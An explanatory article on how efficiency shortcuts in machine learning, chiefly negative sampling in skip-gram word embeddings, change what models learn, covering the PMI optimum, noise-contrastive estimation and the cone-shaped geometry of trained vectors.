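# Unintended side effects of efficiency tricks in machine learning

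## What is a computational shortcut, and when does it have a side effect?

Machine learning fits a program's numerical settings to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. For large models, the exact calculation that a training method requires often takes too much time or memory. Practitioners therefore sample part of the calculation, stop it early, split it across several machines or use less precise numbers. These shortcuts save time or memory, but some also change what the model learns. The change can go unnoticed because few people run the exact calculation for comparison.

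Shortcuts are attractive because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Consider a model that predicts which words appear near a given word in a text. It stores a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and it scores a candidate by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, used about 70,000 words and 50 numbers per word. At that size, scoring the whole vocabulary takes 70,000 × 50, or 3.5 million, multiplications per prediction. Scoring only the word that occurred and five words drawn at random takes 6 × 50, or 300. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), which introduced this shortcut, puts typical vocabularies higher, at 100,000 to 10 million words, and reports training on a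 billion words of news.

### What training consists of

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An embedding is a vector of weights that represents a word, an item or some other object. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. For the word model above, it is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words that actually appear nearby.

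The softmax turns the scores of all candidate words into probabilities that sum to one, by the rule p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where s(w) is the score of word w and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00 after exponentiation, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The denominator takes the most computation, because even the probability of a single word depends on the scores of all the words.

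The gradient is the rate at which the objective changes as each weight changes. Training consists of many gradient updates, each of which moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the objective. With the softmax, each update affects the score of every word. If the first of the three words above is the right answer, the update raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.67 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09. Practitioners usually average the gradients of a group of examples, called a batch, before each step, because going through all the data for every step would be far too slow.

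Computers also store only a limited number of digits for each value, and the resulting error is called floating-point rounding. This error can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run, split long sums into parts and add them in varying orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between runs of the same language model to this dependence on order.

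The softmax still uses a lot of resources in language models, but the main constraint is now memory rather than multiplication. These models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during training they ordinarily store a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the batch. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scores took up 40% of training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and 89% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has about 256,000.

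### Shortcut, side effect, exact reference

A computational shortcut is a change to a training or inference procedure meant to save time, memory or communication without changing what the model learns. (Inference means running a trained model.) A side effect is a systematic difference in the trained model that the shortcut causes and its users did not intend. A difference is systematic if it recurs when someone repeats the training from other random starting values. Side effects are measured against the exact reference, which is the same training run without the shortcut, or the closest feasible approximation. Often only an approximation is available, because people use shortcuts when the full run is impractical.

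Cut Cross-Entropy, a method by Wijmans and colleagues, computes the softmax block by block in a chip's fast memory and never stores the full table of logits. For Gemma 2, this reduced the memory needed to compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, from 24 gigabytes to 1 megabyte. The rearrangement leaves nothing out of the calculation, but the method also skips the gradient for any block in which every probability is below 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024). Wijmans and colleagues reason that the usual 16-bit numbers would lose such small contributions anyway. Skipping these blocks reduced the time to compute the gradient from 314 to 100 milliseconds.

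The exact reference was a standard implementation that skips nothing. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, the version with skips and the reference produced indistinguishable loss curves for four models. In pretraining, the long first phase on general text, the model trained with skips became worse at predicting text it had not seen. Tokens that were rare or absent in the training text were receiving no gradient. The full softmax slightly lowers the scores of these tokens at almost every step, but the filter had removed those small updates. Low-precision sums made the problem worse. The fix was to stop filtering the gradient of the output layer's weights and to use Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and adds it back. The repaired version matched the reference, but it took 268 milliseconds to compute the gradient and used about twice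 the memory for that step. It lost most of the time saved by skipping but kept the large saving from the exact rearrangement.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Leaving out part of a calculation does not by itself cause a side effect. Suppose four training examples would individually shift a weight by 2, 4, 6 and 12 units. The exact update is their mean, 6. A faster procedure uses the shift from one example picked at random. A single draw may give 2 or 12, but the average over many draws approaches 6. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 3.7 for one draw, 0.37 for the mean of 100 draws and 0.037 for the mean of 10,000. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased and measure its scatter by its variance.

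Now suppose the fourth example is a very long document, which the procedure never draws because it takes too long to process. The other three average 4. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is within about 0.02 of 4 but still about 2 units away from the right answer. This kind of estimate of the training update is called a biased gradient. It is wrong on average, so drawing more samples the same way does not correct it.

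With very few samples, a biased procedure can have a lower error than an unbiased one. For a single draw, the procedure that ignores the long document has a typical error of 2.6, compared with 3.7 for the unbiased one. Its error is still lower at two draws, but higher from three draws on. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff in a Sliding Window Implementation of the Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2019) shows the same reversal in simulated training, where the run with biased gradients has a lower error at first but then settles at a fixed error, while the error of the unbiased runs continues towards zero. A short comparison can therefore favour a shortcut that would do worse in a longer one.

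How much harm a bias does depends on whether it shrinks as training nears its goal. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) write the estimated gradient as the true gradient plus a bias plus noise that averages to zero. They assume the squared size of the bias is at most m times the squared size of the true gradient, plus a constant ζ². If the constant is zero and m is below one, the bias shrinks along with the gradient, and training still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, but more slowly. If the constant is above zero, training in general gets only near such a point, and the squared gradient can remain as large as about ζ²/(1 − m). Training can also diverge, as it does in their example of a V-shaped function with a rounded bottom, whose slope always lies between −1 and 1. A constant error of −2 makes every estimated slope negative,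 so every step moves the weight in the same direction, and it passes the minimum and keeps moving away.

Top-k compression belongs to the milder class. When several machines train one model together, each can reduce communication by sending only the k largest entries of its gradient. The method is biased because it always drops the smallest entries, but the error never exceeds a fixed share of the gradient. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) reports that top-k often works better in practice than unbiased rules that choose the entries at random.

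Convergence guarantees of this kind concern only the size of the true gradient, and a large network has many weight settings where that gradient is close to zero. Two runs can both converge and still produce models that have learned different things, so a proof of convergence does not show whether a shortcut changed what the model learned.

### Four routes from shortcut to side effect

A shortcut may train the model on a different objective. Negative sampling, the six-word procedure from the opening example, trains a model to tell an observed pair of words from a few randomly drawn ones. Dyer (2014) showed in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* that this does not in general maximise the softmax likelihood.

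A computational shortcut may bias the gradient without changing the objective. For example, if training on a long sequence traces errors back through only the most recent steps, every update to the network omits the influence of earlier steps.

A shortcut may also let examples influence one another when they should be independent. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using their averages over a group of examples. To save communication, each device commonly computes those averages over only its own micro-batch, the part of a training batch that it processes at one time. The signal for one image then depends on which few other images are in the same micro-batch.

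The remaining kind of shortcut restricts or rounds the weights or their updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, so it can make only some of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning could.

A single method can cause side effects in more than one of these ways. In Cut Cross-Entropy, skipping blocks biased the gradient and summing in low precision added rounding error to it, and each problem needed a separate fix.

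### What falls outside the definition

"Shortcut learning" is a separate subject from computational shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for models that rely on cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) gives the background or texture of an image as examples. This reliance comes from the data, so a model trained on the same images without computational shortcuts could develop it too.

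Programming errors often occur in efficient code too, but they differ from side effects, which persist even when the code does exactly what its designers specified. Gradient accumulation, for example, splits a batch that is too big for memory into parts and adds up their gradients before the update, which should give the same result as processing the batch whole. In October 2024, Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers software library, acknowledged in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) that its training code averaged the parts' average losses, when it should have divided the total loss by the total number of tokens. If one part has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20 and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90, the correct figure is 110/100, or 1.1. The faulty code gave (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5, because it counted each token in the short part nine times as much as a token in the long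 one. Correcting the code removes this discrepancy and still saves memory.

A single operation can also contain both a shortcut and an error. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an approximate search for the most probable next tokens that the company used to speed up text generation in its Claude models. Its engineers had accepted possible inaccuracies among the least probable tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made the search drop the most probable one. Anthropic switched to the exact search, which by then was no longer too slow to use.

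Other accelerations compute the same function as the slow method, apart from rounding. *FlashAttention* (2022) presents one for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. The method calculates attention in tiles that fit into fast on-chip memory, so it accesses slower memory far less often, and it leaves out no terms. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts its speed at two to three times that of standard implementations.

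Rounding alone can change what a model writes. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference decides between them, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests by Yuan and colleagues with 12 hardware and software configurations, in which accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% even though the models always took the highest-scoring token. This variation is noise, and it would be evidence of a side effect only if models trained with the faster method consistently differed in the same direction.

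### Harmful, harmless and useful effects

A side effect, by this definition, is not necessarily a defect. For example, Mimno and Thompson found that negative sampling pushes word vectors into a narrow cone, but such vectors perform as well as or better than those from many comparable methods on the usual tests.

Some shortcuts also improve the result. Mikolov and colleagues sped up training by randomly discarding occurrences of frequent words, with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. With five negative samples per word, the discarding cut training time from 38 to 14 minutes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 58% on analogies of meaning, such as Germany is to Berlin as France is to Paris, but fell from 63% to 61% on grammatical analogies. With hierarchical softmax,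 another faster substitute for the full calculation, the discarding raised accuracy on analogies between phrases from 19% to 47%. It is debatable how much of this is a side effect, because Mikolov and colleagues also meant the discarding to correct the imbalance between frequent and rare words.

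## What does negative sampling teach in place of the full softmax?

Skip-gram, the word model from the opening example, learns embeddings by predicting the neighbours of each word in a text. A window slides along the text, and each position yields several pairs of a word and a context. With a window of two words to either side, the phrase "the cat sat on the mat" gives four pairs for "sat", with the contexts "the", "cat", "on" and "the". Every vocabulary entry has two vectors, one for its use as a word and one for its use as a context, and the score s(w, c) of a pair is the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014), a note on the software that popularised the method, gives a reason for keeping two vectors. Words seldom occur next to themselves, so the pair (dog, dog) needs a low score, but the dot product of a vector with itself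 is never negative. After training, users usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

### The two losses

For one observed pair, the full softmax loss is

−log p(c|w) = −s(w, c) + log Σ exp(s(w, c′)),

where the sum runs over every context c′ in the vocabulary and all logarithms are natural. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) replaces it with

−log σ(s(w, c)) − Σ log σ(−s(w, cᵢ)), for i = 1 to k.

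The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a single score into an estimated probability that the pair came from the text. The method draws the negatives, contexts c₁ to c_k, at random from a noise distribution. Mikolov and colleagues chose each context with probability proportional to its count in the text raised to the power 3/4. They recommended 5 to 20 negatives for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

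The negatives are necessary because the first term alone has a useless solution. As Goldberg and Levy point out, a model could give all words and contexts the same long vector. Every score would then be about 40 and every probability practically 1, but the vectors would not distinguish one word from another.

The full softmax loss and the loss for skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) both raise the score of the observed pair. The softmax also lowers the score of every other context, while SGNS lowers the scores of only the contexts it samples, and it samples "the" far more often than a rare word.

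### From prediction to association

Suppose a text yields a million word-context pairs, and one word accounts for 1,000 of them. Context A occurs in 2,000 pairs, 50 of them with that word. The context "the" occurs in 60,000 pairs, 60 of them with that word.

Under the full softmax, the best possible model reproduces these shares. Zhang, Liu and Biś (2019) show this in *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* by maximising Σ n(c) log p(c), where n(c) is the number of times context c occurs with the word, p(c) is the probability the model gives that context, and the probabilities must sum to one. At the maximum, the ratio n(c)/p(c) is the same for all contexts, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one context to another would increase the sum. Each p(c) therefore equals the context's share of the word's pairs. Context A gets 50/1,000, or 0.05, and "the" ranks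 first with 0.06.

SGNS has a different optimum, which Levy and Goldberg derived in 2014 in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They assume that the noise follows plain word frequency, without the 3/4 power, and that each pair's score can vary independently of the others. They then collect every term in the total objective that depends on the score x of one pair.

The pair occurs n times in the text, and each occurrence contributes log σ(x). It also turns up among the negatives. The word has #(w) pairs, each pair brings k draws, and a share #(c)/|D| of the draws lands on context c, where |D| is the total number of pairs. The expected number of negatives is therefore m = k · #(w) · #(c)/|D|, and each one contributes log σ(−x). The part of the objective to maximise is

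ℓ(x) = n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x).

Its derivative is n σ(−x) − m σ(x). Setting this to zero gives σ(x)/σ(−x) = n/m. The left side simplifies to eˣ, so

x = log(n/m) = log( n · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k.

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The SGNS score therefore equals PMI minus log k at its optimum.

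With k = 5, the two contexts in the example come out as follows.

| Context | Pairs in all | Pairs with the word | Softmax probability | Expected negatives | SGNS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 10 | log(50/10) = 1.61 |
| "the" | 60,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 300 | log(60/300) = −1.61 |

A would appear next to the word twice by chance, so its 50 occurrences are 25 times the chance level. "The" would appear there 60 times by chance and does appear 60 times, so its PMI is zero. A model trained with the full softmax predicts words, so it ranks "the" first as the more likely neighbour. Changing the loss to SGNS makes the model measure association instead, and it ranks A far ahead because A's presence depends on the word.

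The optimum of negative sampling does not approximate the softmax's conditional probability, although Zhang and colleagues, like many others, describe the method as a simple and efficient way to do so. A more accurate approximation of the probabilities 0.05 and 0.06 would not reverse their order by a factor of 25.

### What the 3/4 power changes

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *On SkipGram Word Embedding Models with Negative Sampling*, extended the result to other noise distributions. If Q(c) is the probability of drawing context c as a negative, the best score is

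log( P(w, c) / (P(w) Q(c)) ) − log k,

which is the same as log P(c|w) − log Q(c) − log k. When Q(c) is proportional to P(c) raised to a power α, the score becomes log P(c|w) − α log P(c) plus a constant that is the same for all pairs.

The exponent α therefore sets how much of a context's overall frequency the method subtracts. With α = 1, the score is PMI up to a constant. With α = 0, every context is equally likely to be drawn as a negative, so nothing is subtracted and contexts rank as they do under the softmax. The usual value, 3/4, gives a score much nearer to PMI. In the example, "the" is 30 times as common as A, but with α = 3/4 the method draws it as a negative only about 13 times as often. This shrinks A's lead over "the" from 3.22 under PMI to 2.37. The lead would disappear only if α fell to about 0.05.

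Mikolov and colleagues chose the value 3/4 by experiment rather than deriving it from theory. They tested several noise distributions and reported that the one using 3/4 clearly beat both plain word frequencies and a uniform distribution on every task they tried. Levy and Goldberg found a smaller benefit, "somewhat superior results" on some of the tests of meaning, and used plain frequency in their own experiments.

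### The correction that recovers probabilities

Negative sampling is a simplified version of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 and that Mnih and Teh applied to language models in 2012. NCE also trains a classifier to tell observed contexts from k random ones. It differs in how it converts a score into the probability that a pair is real. In Dyer's notation, with u = exp(s(w, c)) and q(c) for the noise probability, the two rules are

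NCE: u / (u + k q(c))

negative sampling: u / (u + 1).

Under both NCE and negative sampling, the best classifier gives a pair odds of p(c|w) to k q(c) of being real. For A, these odds are 0.05 to 0.01, or 5 to 1. For "the", they are 0.06 to 0.30, or 1 to 5. NCE sets the odds equal to u/(k q(c)), so the noise terms cancel and u equals p(c|w). The scores are then log 0.05 and log 0.06, and "the" is first again. Negative sampling has no k q(c) in its formula, so the score becomes log(p(c|w)/(k q(c))).

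Levy and Goldberg include an extra "− log k" term in the NCE optimum, which would be absent in Dyer's version. The difference depends on whether the correction contains k q(c) or only q(c). The extra term shifts all the scores equally, so it does not affect their order.

NCE is slightly harder to use in practice because it requires the numerical probability of each negative, whereas negative sampling requires only the draws. NCE also needs the values of u to sum to one over the vocabulary. The original method learns that sum as an extra parameter for each input, but Mnih and Teh found that fixing it at 1 worked.

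Dyer argues against negative sampling as a general estimator because, unlike NCE, its gradient does not approach that of the full softmax as the number of negatives, k, grows. The NCE gradient sums, over all contexts, the gap between the observed frequency and u, multiplied by a weight k q(c)/(u + k q(c)). As k grows, this weight approaches 1 for every context, and the gradient approaches that of the full softmax. Negative sampling's rule matches NCE's only if k q(c) = 1 for every context, which requires uniform noise and as many negatives as there are words in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 70,000 words, that means 70,000 negatives per pair, which removes the computational advantage over the full softmax. Dyer concludes that negative sampling suits learning word representations, but that anyone who wants a language model should use NCE.

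This argument applies when someone feeds SGNS scores directly into a softmax. Exponentiating 1.61 and −1.61 gives 5 and 0.2, a ratio of 25 to 1, where the true ratio is 5 to 6. But Wang and colleagues show that the probabilities are still recoverable if the vectors are flexible enough. Multiplying 5 and 0.2 by k and by their respective noise probabilities, 0.002 and 0.06, gives the true probabilities, 0.05 and 0.06. The distortion still matters because people use the vectors without this correction, and because real vectors are too short to fit every pair.

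### When the estimates converge on the truth

An estimation method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) examines when two variants of noise contrastive estimation (NCE) are consistent for models that predict a label from an input. A language model is one example, since it predicts a word from the words before it.

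The classification variant, described above, classifies each candidate separately as real or random. It is consistent if the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(s) over all labels, has the same value for every input. If the denominator varies, the method can converge on a wrong answer.

Their counterexample has two equally common inputs and two labels. At the first input, the true weights of the labels are 1 and 3, which sum to 4 and give probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. At the second, both weights are 3, which sum to 6 and give probabilities of 1/2 each. The model has only two adjustable weights, one for the first label at the first input and one shared by the other three cases. The classification variant fits these weights to the probabilities, up to a single common factor. It sets the first weight to 1/4 and the shared one to the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. The odds at the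 first input are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, so the first label gets a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Using more data or more negatives will not correct this error.

The ranking variant puts the true label in a group with K negatives and trains the model to pick it out, using a softmax over the K + 1 corrected scores. The sampled softmax used in recommender systems has nearly the same form. Adding the same amount to every score for an input doesn't change this softmax, so the full softmax's denominator can vary freely from one input to another. Ma and Collins prove that this variant is consistent with any number of negatives, even one, as long as some setting of the model's parameters fits the true probabilities.

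For SGNS, the corresponding condition concerns the sum of Q(c) exp(s(w, c)) over all contexts. The condition holds at the ideal optimum, where this sum is 1/k for every word, but it may not hold with short vectors.

The classification variant has the weaker guarantee, but it did better in Ma and Collins's language-modelling test. They trained recurrent networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The smallest network reached 111.5 with the full softmax, 110.6 with the ranking variant and 104.8 with the classification variant. Both variants used 1,600 negatives for these results. Ma and Collins suggest that the networks were flexible enough to keep the denominator nearly constant, as the classification variant requires.

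They then added a penalty that pushes the denominator towards 1 and applied it to all three methods. The full softmax improved to 105.4, closing nearly all of the gap. With the penalty, the softmax beat the classification variant in the medium network, by 79.9 to 82.5, but lost in the largest, by 77.0 to 75.7. The shortcut's advantage in the smallest network thus seems to have come mainly from a side effect, the pressure towards a constant denominator. The exact method can get the same pressure by adding one term.

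### How closely trained vectors follow the formula

The PMI result assumes that every score can take its own best value. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533, which makes about 36 billion possible pairs. Vectors of 100 numbers provide only 38 million adjustable values, so the scores cannot all reach their best values. Training favours frequent pairs, because a pair's weight in the objective grows with n and m, its counts among the observed pairs and the negatives. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce.

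Levy and Goldberg measured how far the trained vectors fell short of the objective's best value. With k = 5, the shortfall was 39% for vectors of 100 numbers, 36% for 500 and 7% for 1,000. With k = 15, it was between 6% and 8% at all three lengths.

A more direct test compares individual scores with PMI. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, trained 90 models with vectors of 100 numbers on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English. There were 15 random starts for each of six values of K, the number of negatives, from 1 to 20. A regression on 21 selected word pairs gave

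estimate ≈ 0.70 × PMI + 1.57 × log K + 1.57.

Fan compares this with a theoretical prediction of PMI + log K, attributed to Levy and Goldberg, and concludes that training amplifies the coefficient on log K from 1 to 1.57. But the derivation gives a raw score of PMI *minus* log K, and Fan's own definitions agree with it. Fan's estimate adds log K to the raw score, which cancels the shift, so the estimate should equal PMI and the coefficient should be 0 instead of 1.

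Subtracting log K from both sides of the regression gives the raw score as 0.70 × PMI + 0.57 × log K + 1.57. The coefficient on log K should be −1 in theory, but here it is positive. Going from 1 negative sample to 20 should have lowered the scores by 3.0, but in the fitted equation it raises them by 1.7. If the regression used raw scores without the added log K, the conflict is larger, because the coefficient is then 1.57. Either way, the effect of K is reversed rather than amplified.

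A separate test in the same work checks the right prediction, that the average estimate equals PMI, and rejects it in 104 of 108 cases. The residuals Fan reports imply that the estimates were about 4.2 too high on average.

These numbers are weak evidence about SGNS in general. The corpus is less than a thousandth the size of Levy and Goldberg's, and the models answered only 1% to 2% of the analogy questions in a standard test. Many of the 21 pairs consist of very common words such as "of" and "the". A straight line explains 64% of the variation in the estimates. Fan's list of settings omits the exponent of the noise distribution. The usual value of 3/4 would change the target, which could explain part of the intercept but not the sign on log K. Fan presents the result as a description of short vectors, which the derivation does not cover, and on that reading it is consistent with the shortfalls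 that Levy and Goldberg measured. It is unknown whether the sign would still be reversed with more text or longer vectors.

Fan suggests that two effects of k may be interacting. Raising k shifts the target by log k, and it also gives a less noisy sample of the negatives at each step. A NeurIPS peer reviewer of Levy and Goldberg's conference paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had already distinguished these effects and proposed separating them by drawing some number of negatives, averaging their contributions, and multiplying the average by a second number chosen independently. Levy and Goldberg replied with a different check, which they left out of the published version. They fixed k at 1 and made several passes over the text, which also increases the number of negatives the model sees. The extra passes had a negligible effect on accuracy compared with changing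 k. This suggests that the shift matters more, but extra passes also repeat the observed pairs, so the check doesn't isolate the shift as cleanly as the reviewer's proposal would.

### Did the changed objective make better embeddings?

Mikolov and colleagues deliberately gave up the softmax probabilities. They wrote that NCE approximately maximises the softmax likelihood, but that "this property is not important for our application", which was to learn good vectors. They did not identify what the simplified loss would measure instead, so the move to PMI was a side effect.

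Their experiments compared negative sampling with NCE, which differs from it mainly in the correction term. With five negatives each and no discarding of frequent words, the two methods took equally long to train. Negative sampling answered 59% of the analogies correctly and NCE 53%, with a gap of 9 points on analogies of meaning and 3 on grammatical ones. This suggests that measuring association helped, but the result comes from one dataset and one kind of test, with no full-softmax run as an exact reference. They also tested hierarchical softmax, which does produce proper probabilities but changes more than the objective, because it replaces the context vectors with a tree of yes-or-no decisions. It did worse than negative sampling on single words. On phrases, once the training discarded frequent words, it scored 47%, against 42% for negative sampling with 15 negatives.

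To test the objective without sampling, Levy and Goldberg computed the association scores directly. They built a table of PMI − log k from the word counts, replaced the negative entries with zero, and used its rows as word vectors. They also compressed the table to 1,000 numbers per word by singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a smaller one. On two tests that compare the similarity of word pairs with human ratings, the best compressed table reached correlations of 0.69 and 0.74, and the best SGNS model reached 0.67 and 0.72. On a mixed set of analogies, the uncompressed table scored 66% and SGNS 62%. In these tests, association scores did as well without negative sampling as with it, which supports the view that PMI is a good basis for word similarity. Comparisons of word-count methods had reached the same conclusion before SGNS existed.

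Grammatical analogies were the exception, with SGNS answering 63% of them and the best PMI table 47%. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that SGNS benefits from giving more weight to frequent pairs, since questions about grammar depend on common words such as "the" and "had", but they did not test this separately. The uncompressed table came within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the best value of the SGNS objective, far closer than SGNS did, yet it did worse than SGNS on these questions. The reviewer discounted that near-perfect fit because the table sets every entry independently, which makes any objective easier to satisfy, but a better objective value still did not reliably mean better vectors.

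Wang and colleagues compared several noise distributions on twelve datasets and report that the best noise is the distribution of the data itself, which their most successful models approach gradually during training. Under their formula, noise identical to the data would make the ratio inside the logarithm equal to 1 and every optimal score equal to −log k, so the scores would contain no information about association. If their result is right, the benefit must come from the course of training rather than its theoretical end point.

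The derivation also leaves the word vectors partly undetermined, because it fixes only their products with the context vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every word vector and halving the same coordinate of every context vector leaves all the scores unchanged, but it changes the angles between word vectors, which users compare to find similar words. Goldberg and Levy write "We don't really know" when they ask, at the end of their note, why the method produces good word representations.

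## Why do word vectors trained with negative sampling crowd into a narrow cone?

In 2017, Mimno and Thompson found that SGNS word vectors all point roughly the same way, while the context vectors point roughly the opposite way. If word vectors encoded only meaning, those for unrelated words would point in unrelated directions, and the vectors as a whole would spread out around the origin. Such crowding, called anisotropy, also occurs in models that never use negative sampling, which makes its cause harder to establish.

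### The cone and its mirror image

Mimno and Thompson trained the 50-number vectors in the opening example on text8, a widely distributed sample of Wikipedia, with a window of five words. For comparison, they also trained vectors with GloVe, another popular method, which fits the dot products of word and context vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. They then sampled 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and took the dot product of each word's vector with the average of all 400 vectors.

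In SGNS, every word vector had a large, positive dot product with the average word vector. The context vectors had negative dot products with that same average, and almost every pairing of a word with a context had a negative score. In GloVe, the dot products with the average depended on word frequency, with rare words pointing away from it, and each word's two vectors were nearly identical. This is why GloVe users commonly average a word's two vectors, while SGNS users keep only one.

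The cone is narrow enough to fit mostly into one corner of the space. Mimno and Thompson made most entries of the word vectors positive by flipping the sign of some coordinates, then replaced the remaining negative entries with zero. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell only from 0.283 to 0.276 on the SimLex test and from 0.556 to 0.542 on the MEN test.

Increasing the number of negatives from 1 to 15 raised the average product with the mean vector. Ten random starts for each value gave indistinguishable results, so the difference is systematic. Widening the window from 5 to 20 words increased the gap between frequent and rare words but did not change the overall pattern. Lengthening the vectors, to as many as 500 numbers, had a smaller effect than adding negatives.

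A dot product also grows when vectors get longer, so these measurements mix length with direction. Salle and Villavicencio (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Negative (and Positive) Pointwise Mutual Information*, used cosines to remove the effect of length. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They trained SGNS with 1, 2 and 5 negatives on a much larger Wikipedia corpus of 3.8 billion tokens. Here too, as the number of negatives rose, the word vectors lined up more closely with each other and pointed further away from the context vectors.

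### How the negatives push the two sets apart

Mimno and Thompson explain the cone through the SGNS update rule. For a word vector w, an observed context c and S negatives c₁ to c_S, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − σ(w · c)) c − Σ σ(w · cᵢ) cᵢ.

The first term pulls the word towards the observed context, and the second pushes it away from the negatives. Early in training all the dot products are near zero, so every σ is close to 0.5. The observed context and each of the S negatives therefore have a weight of about 0.5, and the negatives together have S times the weight of the context.

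Using several negative samples per observed context pushes all the word vectors in a common direction early in training. Suppose that observed and sampled contexts have the same average vector, m. With five negatives, the average step for every word is proportional to 0.5m − 2.5m, or −2m, whatever the word means. The context vectors move away from the average word vector for the same reason, so any small initial gap between the two averages widens. With one negative, the two terms cancel and this early push disappears.

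The separation gradually slows. Once words and contexts point in opposite directions, their scores are negative, so the weight on each negative sample shrinks and the weight on the observed context grows. Mimno and Thompson report that the two forces reach an equilibrium in which the average weight on observed contexts is S times the average weight on negative samples. The theory in the previous section predicts this ratio if every score can take its own best value, because the pull and push on each pair then cancel.

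They tracked two words with S = 5, and the figures support the claim for only one of them. For "tuesday", the average weights were 0.693 for observed contexts and −0.138 for negatives. Five times 0.138 is 0.690, which almost exactly matches 0.693. For "the", the weights were 0.581 and −0.182. Five times 0.182 is 0.910, so the negatives still outweighed the observed contexts by more than half. Training may not have settled for "the", or vectors of 50 numbers may be too short to fit all the contexts of such a common word. Two words are too few to tell which explanation is right. However, the account of the early phase doesn't depend on the equilibrium.

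### A shared direction can replace a missing constant

A second possible explanation concerns the optimum that SGNS training approaches, rather than how training starts. At that optimum, the score for a pair is its PMI minus log k, where k is the number of negatives (Mimno and Thompson's S). With five negatives, every score is 1.61 lower than the PMI. The PMI of randomly paired words and contexts averages zero or less, so their scores average −1.61 or less.

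Many models would handle this with a bias term, an adjustable number added to the score. Standard SGNS has no bias term, so it can produce a constant only through the dot product. It can do this by giving every word vector a component of length 1.27 in one direction and every context vector a component of the same length in the opposite direction. These components add −1.61 to the dot product of every pair, and the remaining dimensions are free to represent differences in meaning. The word vectors would then form a cone and the context vectors its mirror image, as observed.

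GloVe has a bias term for each word and each context. *Linking GloVe with word2vec* (2014) examined these terms after training on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that they correlated well with the logarithms of the word counts. The bias terms therefore reduce the need for GloVe's vectors to represent such offsets.

The bias explanation is an inference from the formula. No one appears to have published the obvious test, which is to add a bias to SGNS and measure the cone again. *Bayesian Neural Word Embedding* (2016) writes out SGNS with biases, which often absorb a word's frequency or an item's popularity, but then omits them because their contribution was "marginal" in initial experiments. This leaves open how the biases would have affected the angles between vectors.

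Salle and Villavicencio also studied LexVec, which provides indirect evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. LexVec fits the dot products directly to a table of PMI values by minimising the squared error. It samples observed pairs and negatives much as SGNS does, but its target contains no log k and it has no bias terms. Salle and Villavicencio replaced any PMI below −2 with −2, which gives pairs that never occur together a finite target. Unlike SGNS, LexVec also works without negatives, so vectors trained with and without them can be compared.

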